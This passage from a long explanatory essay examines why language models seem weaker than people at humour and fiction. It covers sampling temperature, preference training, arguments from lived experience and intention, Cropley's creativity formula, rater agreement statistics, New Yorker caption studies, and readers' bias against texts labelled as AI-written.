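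### Why more randomness doesn't solve the problem

An obvious remedy for answers that are too alike is to raise the model's temperature, which makes its sampling more random. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the coffee example, a temperature of 3 would undo the exponent of 3 and return the jokes' probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

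But raising the temperature narrows the gap in probability between good and bad answers. In the formula, dividing by 3 restores the base probabilities but also cuts the effect of true quality to a third. This didn't matter for the three coffee jokes because they were equally good. A real model can produce a vast number of bad jokes, and many of those would become more likely too.

Models also apply temperature one word at a time, so the risk of a mistake grows with each word. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 300-word story has about a 74% chance of containing none. If a higher temperature raises the risk to 1% per word, the chance falls to about 5%. A story needs surprising choices in a few places and ordinary ones nearly everywhere else, but raising the temperature makes surprising choices more likely throughout.

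Wenger and Kenett found that higher temperatures made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, which summarises the published version of their study. Higher temperatures had raised GPT-4's score on the ordinary word test, but a list of unrelated words doesn't have to make sense. Nakajima and colleagues found that even on that test, novelty rose with temperature in some model families and fell in others.

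Developers can limit the loss of variety by raising the temperature while ruling out words that are far less likely than the best candidate. Jiang and colleagues tried one such method, called min-p, at a temperature of 2. It made near-identical answers rarer, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure doesn't show that the variety is permanently lost, especially as min-p's own human tests, once reanalysed, showed no gain in variety. They instead reworded their requests, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea then fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

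### Whether sameness makes a joke worse

Raters in MWAHAHA and the *Onion* comparison see jokes one at a time or in pairs, so they can't mark a model down for repeating itself in other jokes. A narrower range of outputs can explain low ratings in tests like these only if the answers that training favours are weaker than the ones it removes.

Language models may be weaker at humour because a joke depends on surprise, and readers are most likely to have already heard the most probable joke. A good wedding speech can still embarrass the speaker if the previous speech opened the same way. But the raters in preference training saw answers one at a time or in pairs, and they chose the familiar ones. If readers share those raters' tastes, preference training should make a single joke more popular, although readers would tire of the similarity over a hundred jokes.

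Narrowing does more obvious harm to a writer who asks for many jokes and keeps the best. Suppose the third coffee joke would suit a particular audience far better than the other two. In ten requests, the writer would fail to get that joke about 11% of the time with the base model and about 60% of the time with the trained model at an exponent of 3.

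## The view that models lack experience, intention and an audience

If weak jokes and stories come from a missing answer key or from preference training, developers might be able to fix them with a better judge or different training. Some critics see a more basic problem in what a model is. They argue that a model can't write a great story because it has never lived, because it means nothing by its words, or because it has never faced an audience. People often treat these as one argument, but they have different premises, and not all of them imply that readers will rate a model's work lower.

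### Writing from a life

The critic Adam Kirsch (2026), in *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, argues from experience. His reasoning has four steps:

1. All writing follows conventions, because knowing a language means knowing how other people use it.
2. A great writer goes beyond the conventions and uses language in new ways to communicate new kinds of experience.
3. Writers can do this only because they can draw on something outside language, which is their experience of the world.
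4. A model has no access to anything outside language, so it can only rearrange conventions.

Kirsch tested this by asking ChatGPT for stories. When he asked for one about the triumph of evil, it wrote about a city built around a giant clock, whose people lose their freedom without noticing. He then asked for a more literary version and one in the style of Jane Austen's period, and the sentences changed but the story still had a clear moral. When he simply asked for a story, it wrote about a frog who solves a mystery by listening to everyone, and a lighthouse keeper who turns down a king's reward. Kirsch finds these lessons banal because people say such things all the time.

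The stories are good evidence that ChatGPT moralises, but they don't show why. Kirsch used a chatbot that had been through preference training, and the raters may have liked a tidy moral. A base model has no more life experience than the chatbot built from it, yet in West and Potts' poetry contests the base model wrote the most original poem every time. Lack of experience can't explain that difference, though it could explain why neither model writes like a great poet. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has "no experience of style at all", but a model can produce that sentence whether or not it is true.

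The third step is open to doubt because experience can also reach a writer through other people's words. Caroll's *The only thing human writers can do that AI can never learn* traces Kafka's story of a man who turns into a bug to the disgust with which Kafka's father looked at him. Kafka had experienced that disgust first-hand but had to invent the transformation. A model has learned from a vast number of descriptions of disgust, so Kirsch needs to explain why descriptions aren't enough.

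Perhaps the best reason for this view is that nobody has described everything yet, so a writer out for a walk can notice something new that a model can't know unless somebody tells it. This would leave models able to imitate a life but not to add to it. Garrett Millerick's AI double had 15 years of his stand-up to learn from, but it has had no experiences of its own to joke about. Still, trained writers mostly preferred a model's imitations of great authors to their own peers' attempts once researchers had given the model those authors' complete works, according to Cooperman (2026), in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*.

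### One poem and two experts

Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist and published poet, compared one of his own poems with one by GPT-5 in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025). A line in a television drama, in which a dying prince searches the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness, had moved him to write his poem, "The Sifter". He gave GPT-5 the same line and asked for a poem of the same length, 18 lines. He had worked on his own poem on and off for three and a half months, while GPT-5's began to appear after about 15 seconds.

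"The Sifter", the human poem, alternates two formal six-line stanzas with two bare three-line fragments of memory. GPT-5 wrote rhyming couplets with four beats to a line, such as "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Holyoak showed both poems, unlabelled, to a senior poet who is also a critic and to an award-winning young poet. Both correctly identified the AI poem. The senior poet called it "a closed system of platitudes", and the younger one found it "pretty unoriginal and bland". Both noticed that the human poem had more varied stanzas, and Holyoak concludes that "The Sifter" uses formal complexity to express a more nuanced view of its subject.

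The comparison used one poem from each side and two readers, so it can't show how often experts would prefer human poems or recognise a model's. Two people guessing would both be right one time in four. The experts also knew that one poem came from an AI, so they may have looked harder for faults in the one they suspected. GPT-5 had one attempt at a short request, while Holyoak spent months rejecting his own ideas. He accepts that better prompts or extra training could improve a model's poems. The senior expert remarked that a person could easily have written the AI poem.

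The study is more useful for describing what experts mean by complexity and recording where a poem comes from. Holyoak's house had burned down two months before he saw the drama, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins. The two fragments come from sea grass he saw in Sweden and the first look his newborn son gave him. These details support Kirsch's view. But the image of "last year's first snowflake" began with a search in a rhyming dictionary, and Holyoak lives in southern California, where he says it never snows.

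### Whether someone has to mean it

Holyoak also argues that a work's origin matters. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. He thinks art is partly like the footprint, because part of what makes a work of art excellent is that it expresses somebody's authentic feelings or point of view. He concludes that a model's art will always be fake, however good it looks, because a model has no self or feelings to express.

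Others emphasise choice. *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) argues that creating a novel or a painting takes a kind of choice that is alien to AI. *Is Flourishing Forestalled?* (Mostly About Stories) argues that interpreting words stops being worth the reader's time unless they "feel chosen". On this view, ghost-writing is a lesser offence than using a model, because a person chose the words, even if someone else is named as the author. The same applies to Raymond Carver's stories, which his editor Gordon Lish cut very heavily.

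*LLMs and Literature*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that writing is good if it makes a reader think or feel, and that it is odd to insist on intention in a text when a sunset can move people although nobody intended it. One commenter objected that a sunset is neutral, whereas a model's text carries values from its training. Another pointed out that Sylvia Plath took her own life soon after *The Bell Jar* appeared, and that readers who know this read the novel differently. The essay's argument is stronger against the claim that a text without an author is worthless than against the claim that an author adds something, because readers do value knowing that a person went through what a book describes.

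A third view is that individual authors deserve less credit. Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* discusses the views of the scholar Leif Weatherby, who criticises humanists for ignoring the large systems, above all language, that produce culture. If much of a poem's meaning comes from the language, a model that has learned the language may have more of what a poem needs than Holyoak allows.

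Whether or not it is correct, the footprint argument can't explain a gap in blind ratings. If a person and a model wrote the same poem word for word, Holyoak would value the two differently, but a rater who didn't know the source would have to give them the same score. The argument can explain a different effect, in which readers mark a text down after learning that a machine wrote it.

The argument from choice predicts a fault that readers could find without knowing who wrote the text. If nobody chose the words, some of them should have no purpose that a reader can identify. A commenter on *LLMs and Literature* questioned a line in a fantasy story by Claude Opus 4.6, in which sunlight falls through a market roof "in long golden razors". He could not work out what "razors" added to the description of the light. Many human writers also produce lines like that, but a careful one would probably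 cut it.

### Comedy in front of an audience

One argument is that models are worse at humour because they can't learn from an audience. Comedians can't tell at a desk which jokes will work, but laughter or silence shows them immediately, and by failing in front of people night after night they learn what to keep. Stewart Lee, for example, performs a new show many times in one London theatre before he takes it on tour. A model usually doesn't find out whether anyone laughed at its jokes.

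Comedians also use the audience during the show. Esteban Gast, one of three comedians who competed against ChatGPT, told the radio station KCRW after the contest that comedians build a shared language with a room, respond to it in real time and create inside jokes. The comedians were winning easily, but ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because its developers didn't allow it to make fun of people.

A live response matters much less for written humour. Writers can't adjust a headline while someone is reading it, and satirical headlines are one of the forms in which an old version of ChatGPT matched professionals. The lack of an audience might matter more in longer comic writing, since a humorist who has spent years in front of audiences draws on that experience when writing.

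Language models do get some audience feedback, because the raters in preference training act as a slow and crude audience. The lack of a better audience is largely the same problem as the lack of an answer key, since there is no reliable measure of whether a joke is funny. Unlike the lack of lived experience, this is a practical problem, and a developer could try to solve it with real listeners or with a model trained to predict their laughter.

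Millerick competed with his AI double in front of an Edinburgh audience every night. The Royal Institution's *Comedy vs AI* (2026), which advertises the next stage, describes the results as "fascinating, unexpected and slightly terrifying" but gives no figures. The organisers won't record live audience data at that event, so it can't show whether a model gets funnier by listening to an audience.

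### A limit of 0.25

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, gives the claim of a fixed limit a mathematical form. Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both effective and original. Cropley scores each quality from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores, as Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains. He takes effectiveness from $p$, the probability that the model gives to the next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" has a high probability and makes sense, but it surprises nobody. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. Cropley therefore sets novelty at $1 - p$, so that creativity is

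$$C = p(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{4} - \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term can't be negative, so $C$ is at most 0.25, which it reaches only when $p$ is one half. Cropley places that score at the boundary between amateur and professional work. He told his employer, the University of South Australia (2025), that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but "an LLM never will."

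The algebra is correct, and multiplying the two qualities is reasonable, since a work that lacks either one isn't creative. But the conclusion depends on the premise that a word's probability measures the effectiveness of the whole work. Suppose each word in a 100-word poem has a probability of one half. The probability of the whole poem is then about 1 in $10^{30}$. If $p$ is the probability of the whole poem, its effectiveness is practically zero, and so is that of nearly every other poem of that length, good or bad. If $p$ is the probability of each word, the ideal poem is one in which every word had a probability of one half, and nobody has shown that such poems are good.

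The formula also doesn't depend on who chose the words. A model can assign a probability to every word of *Hamlet*, and $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25 for each. The limit would apply to Shakespeare too if Cropley didn't measure human creativity in another way.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well rare wording tracks creativity. They had 26 professional writers read fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by models, and judge whether particular expressions were novel, made sense and suited their context. They also measured by computer how rare each expression's wording was. Of the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% did not count as creative, while a quarter of the creative expressions had more ordinary wording than average. For example, "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses very common strings of words, but a writer judged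 it a creative way to show emotional distance.

The study also gives Cropley some support. In the human fiction, rarer wording suited its context as often as common wording did. In passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer wording suited its context less often, and the effect was stronger in the newer and larger OLMo-2. In a small follow-up with five passages each, the odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the *New Yorker* authors. Models may therefore face a worse trade-off between novelty and sense than good writers do, but this is a measurable tendency that could change. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in models' ideas for using everyday objects, where originality and usefulness had a correlation of −0.49, weaker than the −1 that Cropley's formula requires.

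A fairer test scores novelty and usefulness separately for a complete idea. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with problems such as reducing plastic waste. Five people rated the ideas without knowing where they came from, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings, as Cropley does. Ideas from human teams averaged 0.151, while single models averaged between 0.253 and 0.306. The best idea from a team of models scored 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the best human idea. The teams of models produced 4,541 ideas and the human teams 341, so the two best scores are hard to compare. But the cutoff for the top 5% of ideas was also higher for the models, at 0.47 against 0.31. The people's ideas, rather than the models', tended to be either novel or useful and rarely both.

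These results don't contradict the algebra, because a rating of 0.5 isn't a probability of 0.5. They do show that a model's idea can score high on both qualities when people judge it as a whole. The tasks asked only for ideas, which models had handled better than stories in earlier studies, so the results don't show that a model can write a great novel.

### Surprise and likely words

A related argument is that models can't be funny, because jokes need surprise and models choose likely words. *Assistance not Usurpation* makes the general version of this claim, that choosing the most probable continuation creates an "insurmountable novelty ceiling".

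Models don't always choose the most probable word. UBC's *Why AI can’t take over creative writing* compares the process to drawing words from a hat that holds more copies of the likelier ones, so an unlikely word sometimes comes out. But an unlikely word isn't enough to make a joke. According to incongruity theory, one of the main accounts of humour, a joke leads the listener to expect one thing and then delivers another. In many versions of the theory, the listener must also resolve the incongruity by finding a second reading in which the surprising part makes sense. In the pun about the banker who had lost interest, the second meaning of "interest" provides that reading. "Growling cloud" is just as unexpected after "The cat sat on the", but it gives the listener nothing to work out. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in Saakyan and colleagues' study when it had a character pray "in a whisper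 that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that one reader judged unsuited to its context.

The argument also fails to distinguish the listener's surprise from the model's. Suppose a listener would give a punchline a 2% chance, while a model that has prepared for it gives it 60%. Surprise is often measured in bits as $-\log_2 p$, with one bit being the surprise of a coin toss. The punchline's surprise is then 5.6 bits for the listener but only 0.7 for the model. A human comedian isn't surprised by the punchline either, because they wrote the rest of the joke to lead up to it. Models can prepare for a later word in a similar way. Holyoak describes research on Claude 3.5 Haiku which found that possible rhymes are already active inside the model at the start of a line and influence the words that come before the rhyme.

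Whether a likely sequence of words surprises listeners depends on what they already know. In the extreme case, a model has memorised a joke and may assign a probability close to 1 to every word. The same joke can still amuse a child who has never heard it, though probably not an adult who has heard it twenty times. A comedian who can see the room can judge what listeners already know much better than a model answering a stranger.

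### Whether the limit moves

If models write badly because they lack experience, intention and an audience, new models should face the same limit as old ones. The literary magazine AGNI published a reply to the critic William Deresiewicz, who had given assurances that AI will never rival human creativity. The reply compares him to someone who saw the first cars speed up from a running pace to sixty miles an hour and took comfort in thinking nothing would ever go faster than sound.

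One commenter on *LLMs and Literature* complained that models lose track of where characters are standing and what they are wearing, and that their similes often fail. The essayist replied with an undressing scene by GPT-5.2. GPT-2 used to have characters take off their trousers two or three times, but GPT-5.2 avoided that mistake. The essayist judged the scene accurate, although a coat left hanging over a chair later turns up on the floor. The commenter then tried Claude Opus 4.6. He disliked its mention of golden razors but admired a simile that called a stone-faced buyer as legible as a cliff, "if you knew how to read geology". He concluded that his criticisms were gradually going out of date. This is one reader's opinion, and a model can improve for years and still stop short of greatness. But each time a new model corrects one of these faults, it becomes less likely that the fault came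 from lacking a body or a life.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel sees no such progress. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out*, he argues that models are tools and imitators, so the quality of their output depends on what a person puts in. Six years after GPT-3, he says, writing has had no equivalent of "move 37", AlphaGo's famously creative move in Go. When he asked Anthropic's latest model for a children's book, the story ended with the message "You shine by being yourself". He also cites a study of Amazon ratings, in which the average book got worse after 2022, the top 1,000 in each category improved somewhat, and the top 100 stayed about the same.

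Other evidence supports Hoel's view that prompts matter a great deal. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) reports a strong link between the creativity of a prompt and that of the output, but also holds that AI agents already produce valuable, novel and surprising results. The poet Katha Pollitt wrote in The Nation that she asked Grok for a poem in her style and that each revision made it worse. The Amazon figures are weaker evidence about what models can do, because they measure what people chose to publish and buy, and the best-selling authors may hardly have used models to write.

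Hoel's comparison with Go also supports a different explanation, which is that writing has no agreed way to score an attempt. AlphaGo's games could be scored because the rules of Go determine who wins. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that scored its attempts, and notes that this kind of search works less well where people disagree about what counts as good. The lack of an agreed score would therefore explain the absence of a move 37 in writing at least as well as the nature of language models does.

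Mathematics can help separate the two explanations, because Hoel expects the same outcome there as in writing. He predicts that the top 100 mathematics papers of 2030 won't look spectacularly different from those of 2020. AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics, so his prediction looks doubtful four years before 2030. Those systems had no more life experience than the ones that write children's books, but they worked in a field where proofs can be checked.

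## The view that scoring produces much of the gap

Models may write better jokes and stories than their scores suggest, because the people who score them disagree about what is good and often know, or think they know, which texts a machine wrote. Researchers also tend to compare a model's ordinary output with the best of a large body of human work. This argument is mainly about human raters, but AI judges make errors too. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), three models put human jokes in the right order of funniness only 51% to 54% of the time.

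### The score ceiling

Suppose 60% of people find joke A funnier than joke B. A judge who always predicts a vote for A will be right for 60% of voters, and no judge can do better without knowing something about the particular voter. The score ceiling for this pair is therefore 60%, and a judge who reaches it has made the best possible prediction every time. More generally, if a share $q$ of people prefer A, the ceiling is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$.

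Researchers rarely know $q$, but they can estimate the ceiling from how often two raters agree. Two people chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With $q = 0.6$ this is 52%, hardly more than two coin tosses would give.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts each chose the funnier of two *New Yorker* captions in about 100 pairs. Two experts agreed 77% of the time when the crowd had ranked one caption around 10th and the other around 1000th, and 68% of the time when the ranks were around 30th and 300th. This disagreement limits the best possible score at predicting one expert's choice to between 77% and 87% for the first group of pairs, and between 68% and 80% for the second. The lower limits apply if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher ones if every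 pair split them in the same proportions.

The highest achievable score is much higher when the answer key averages many votes. If 60% of voters prefer joke A, always choosing A matches only 60% of individual votes but matches the majority every time. Vural and colleagues' caption tests used averaged votes, so disagreement among readers explains less of o3's shortfall on the top-ten task, where it scored 69%, than it would if the key had been one person's vote.

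### How well people agree

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call half of all jokes funny at random will agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, like the kappa statistic, allows for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it also works for scales, where it can treat a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5.

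People agree fairly well about whether something is a joke but hardly agree about how funny it is. In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017), volunteers marked tweets as humorous or not and rated the humorous ones. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57 on whether a tweet was humorous and 0.16 on how funny it was. Among the eleven volunteers who each tagged more than a thousand tweets, the figures were somewhat higher, at 0.63 and 0.26. The three people who checked *HumorGen*'s results agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes. If that means all three agreed, choosing at random would have given 25%.

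Agreement about stories can be better, as with the kappa of 0.66 that Hou and colleagues found for originality.

Psychologists usually deal with disagreement between judges by averaging their ratings. Teresa Amabile set out the standard method, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. Several people who know the field rate every work independently, in random order, and compare the works with one another instead of with a fixed standard. The researcher doesn't define creativity for them. If their ratings agree reasonably well, the researcher uses the average as the score.

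Averaging can turn very weak agreement into a dependable score. If the ratings of two people correlate at $r$, the average ratings of two panels of $k$ people should correlate at

$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is called the reliability of the panel's average. Even a perfect judge of what people in general find funny could correlate with one panel's scores at only $\sqrt{R}$, because the rest of the variation comes from who was on the panel. The table uses alpha for the funniness of the Spanish tweets as a rough value for $r$.

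| Raters per joke | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Humour studies often use three raters, which is far too few at this level of agreement. Some jokes also need more raters than others. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) collected funniness ratings for edited news headlines. The ratings of one headline had a standard deviation of 0.9 with the word "puppies" and 0.4 with "pennies", so the "puppies" version would need about five times as many raters for an equally precise average.

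Random disagreement among raters lowers a model's score when the task is to predict their votes, but it can't make a model's jokes lose to human ones. Suppose every joke by a professional is better than every joke by a model, but raters pick the better joke only 60% of the time. The professional will get 60% of the votes, which looks like a narrow lead. Random errors push a comparison towards an even split, so they tend to hide a gap between models and people rather than create one. If scoring does create a gap, the cause must be something that favours one side, such as the choice of human work used for comparison.

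### The best of six thousand

Suppose the quality of captions written by a model and by a magazine's readers follows the same bell curve. If the model wrote ten captions and the readers sent in 6,000, the model's best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the readers' best about 3.7. The readers' best caption would be far funnier than the model's only because they submitted more captions.

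Many comparisons in humour and fiction have some of this imbalance. Kim and Chilton's top Instagram comments had this advantage, as did the top half of people in the Montréal word test. Published stories have it too, because their writers revised them and editors chose them from many submissions.

Whether such a comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. An editor who needs one caption doesn't care how many bad ones other people sent in. To find out whether a model is less funny than people, a researcher should give both the same number of attempts and select from them in the same way.

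More attempts would help a model less if its captions were all similar in quality. If the model's spread were half as wide as the readers', the best of its 6,000 captions would be only about 1.9 of the readers' standard deviations above the mean. Narrower output could therefore cause a real gap at the top even if the averages were equal. Someone would also have to pick out the best caption for the extra attempts to help.

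### The New Yorker caption ratings

The largest collection of humour ratings comes from *The New Yorker*, which prints a cartoon without a caption each week and invites readers to supply one. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published the ratings from 365 of these contests in *Humor in AI*. The magazine's staff removed entries that were offensive or made no attempt at humour. Members of the public then rated the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3).

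The contests received 284 million ratings in total, and an average contest had 6,044 captions and almost 780,000 ratings. A program showed promising captions more often, so captions in the top 5% averaged 821 ratings each, while those in the bottom half averaged about 85. Ratings between 1 and 3 can't have a standard deviation above 1, so the average of 821 ratings has a standard error of at most 0.035. The top ten captions in a contest scored 0.61 points higher than the average caption, so chance differences in who voted can't explain much of their lead.

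Good comic writing can also score badly on this scale. The average caption was rated 1.21 and the top ten averaged 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny". If the bottom of the scale were 0% and the top 100%, these ratings would be 11% and 41%. A score of 41% would look weak for a model on a maths exam, but here it puts a person's caption among the ten best of about 6,000.

#### Comparing captions in groups

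Before testing any model's captions, Zhang and colleagues looked for a reliable judge. They gave people and models the familiar task of telling a contest's top ten captions from those ranked 1000 to 1009. They also added a version in which the judge sees all ten captions from each group and decides which group is funnier. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | One caption from each group | Ten captions from each group |
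|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 60.8 | about 57.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| Former *New Yorker* cartoon editor | not tested | 94.3 |

The editor's 94% is much higher than the 60% that a professional caption writer got on a similar task in Vural and colleagues' study, but the editor saw ten captions from each group and the writer saw only one, which makes the task much harder. If the editor judged each caption separately, with independent errors, his advantage from seeing ten would be a factor of √10, and his 94% on groups would correspond to about 69% on single pairs. That is only moderately higher than the caption writer's score and level with o3's. The crowd workers gained nothing from seeing ten captions, perhaps because few of them read all twenty carefully.

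Even so, the expert's 94% accuracy in predicting the crowd's preferences is a serious problem for the view that scoring produces most of the gap. If funniness were only a matter of personal taste, no one person could predict those preferences so well. Individual votes are hard to predict, but average taste is stable enough for an expert to recognise and, in principle, for a model to learn to satisfy. But the result comes from one expert, who appears to be Robert Mankoff, one of the study's authors, and he may have seen some of the captions before.

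#### GPT-4 and Claude against four tiers

Zhang and colleagues next had models write ten captions for each of 91 cartoons and compared them with four groups of ten human captions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The second column is an estimate of how far above the average caption each human group would be if quality followed a bell curve.

| Human captions | Standard deviations above average | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
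|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1–10 | 3.2 | 33.5 | 44.5 | 54.4 |
| Ranked 200–209 | 1.8 | 52.8 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Ranked 1000–1009 | 1.0 | 62.1 | 79.1 | 81.9 |
| Around the median | 0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

A model as funny as the average contestant would tie with the median group and lose to the other three. GPT-4 Turbo rated all three models much funnier than the average contestant, and ranked Claude 3 Opus above the top ten slightly more than half the time.

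Human judges disagreed sharply. Six crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the top ten about 35% of the time, and a former *New Yorker* editor preferred them only 1.6% of the time. In the earlier reliability test, captions ranked about 1000th had beaten the top ten about 42% of the time with crowd workers and 6% of the time with the editor. The judges therefore seem to have found Claude's captions no funnier than those ranked about 1000th, although the two tests did not use the same set of cartoons.

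If Claude's captions were level with the 1000th caption, they would still be in the top sixth of entries. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to compare Claude's captions with the median group, so the human votes don't show whether Claude was funnier than the average contestant. The 1.6% doesn't show this either, because a good judge would also prefer the top ten to ten ordinary human captions nearly every time.

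The editor's reasons suggest that some of the gap was real. He found the human captions better phrased and more concise, and added that AI "tends to be too verbose in almost any task". For a cartoon of aliens lost in a shopping mall, GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!", while the editors chose "Oh sure, now you look at a map." The human caption is shorter and also fits any couple arguing in a car.

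Selection improved a weaker model's captions overall, but not its best caption. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote 50 captions for each cartoon, and a reward model trained on the public's ratings kept the top ten. This raised Mistral's win rate against the median group from 26% to 36%. In a second test, where an AI judge compared only the funniest caption from each group, its win rate fell slightly, from 13% to 10%.

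These models are all old now, but the study is still useful because it compared one set of model captions with several levels of human work. A comparison with only the top ten would have made even a good amateur look bad.

### What readers believe about the author

Readers can also favour a text because of who they think wrote it. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) tested this with 1,682 adults, who each read one of six short stories (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Three stories came from literary magazines and collections, and ChatGPT wrote the other three to match (Darth Sahara, 2026, *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*). The researchers told each reader either that a person had written the story or that an AI had, and for some readers this was false.

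Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written a story raised its ratings by about 3%, so ChatGPT's stories scored highest when readers thought a person had written them. If the two effects simply add up, ChatGPT's stories would still have led by about 3% for quality if every story had been labelled correctly.

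The study had enough readers to make the averages for these six stories quite precise, but three human stories and three by ChatGPT are too few to represent human or machine fiction. Three other magazine stories might have beaten ChatGPT's. Darth Sahara notes that the study did not compare originality, literary skill or the ability to write longer works.

Sears and Weisberg also asked readers whether a person or AI had written unlabelled stories. In one experiment, 424 people were right 39.9% of the time, and in another, 481 people were right 52.0% of the time. The first result is too far below 50% to be chance, so those readers probably noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion. Readers who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Weisberg told the news agency dpa that people underestimate AI because they assume creative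 writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

Earlier experiments also found that readers mark down work they think a machine wrote. Smithsonian Magazine reports on a 2024 study of 696 people, in which those who believed a poem's author was human rated it more highly. Martin and Haverals asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a literary style (Princeton CDH, 2025). Swapping the human and AI labels changed people's judgements of the same text, and AI judges showed the same bias.

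The effect is hard to remove. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg describes attempts to reduce it by changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none worked reliably. PsyPost reports that the researchers also used award-winning stories by people, and that readers were just as harsh when told the writer had used AI as a tool.

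Most of the comparisons between models and people described so far were blind, so label effects may explain everyday opinion better than they explain those results. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story knows that a machine wrote it, and so doesn't read it as they would a story in a magazine.

University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a 2024 study in which readers liked stories less when they were labelled as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Readers also found ChatGPT's stories less engaging than the human versions. In the 2026 experiment, the label still mattered, but ChatGPT's stories were more engaging than the human ones. The two studies used different stories, so better models may not fully explain the reversal.

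### The dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove"

A 2026 dispute showed how strongly belief about authorship can affect a story's reputation. On 12 May, the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". According to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), the detection program Pangram classified Nazir's story and stories by two other winners since 2012 as at least partly AI-written. Kejera objects that such programs are unreliable and biased against writers of non-standard English.

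The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories, and named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

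The case is therefore no evidence that a model can write a prize-winning story, but it does show readers and judges responding to the same prose in opposite ways. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story original and "deeply moving", while readers on social media pointed to features of its style as signs that a machine had written it. The Caine Prize for African Writing upheld its award in November after a similar allegation, and NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that all the authors accused in such cases that year were nonwhite. Suspicion that a machine wrote a story can lower a human writer's standing as easily as a model's.

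### Experts and ordinary readers

Ordinary readers now sometimes prefer a model's short fiction to a professional's. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an online test with eight stories of about 350 words, four by ChatGPT 5 and four by professional authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters rated an AI story highest and preferred the AI stories on average. Three of the top four were by ChatGPT, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. As a group, the voters correctly identified three stories as human or AI, got three wrong and couldn't decide on two. Four stories from each side is a very small sample, and authors who usually write long novels may not be at their best in 350 words.

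Random errors can explain why crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 35% of the time and the editor only 1.6% of the time. Both favoured the human captions, but the workers were much worse at recognising the top ten, and their choices were closer to an even split. Random errors can't explain the reversed preference in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, because they can't push a group past 50%. In that study, the public and the experts rewarded different qualities.

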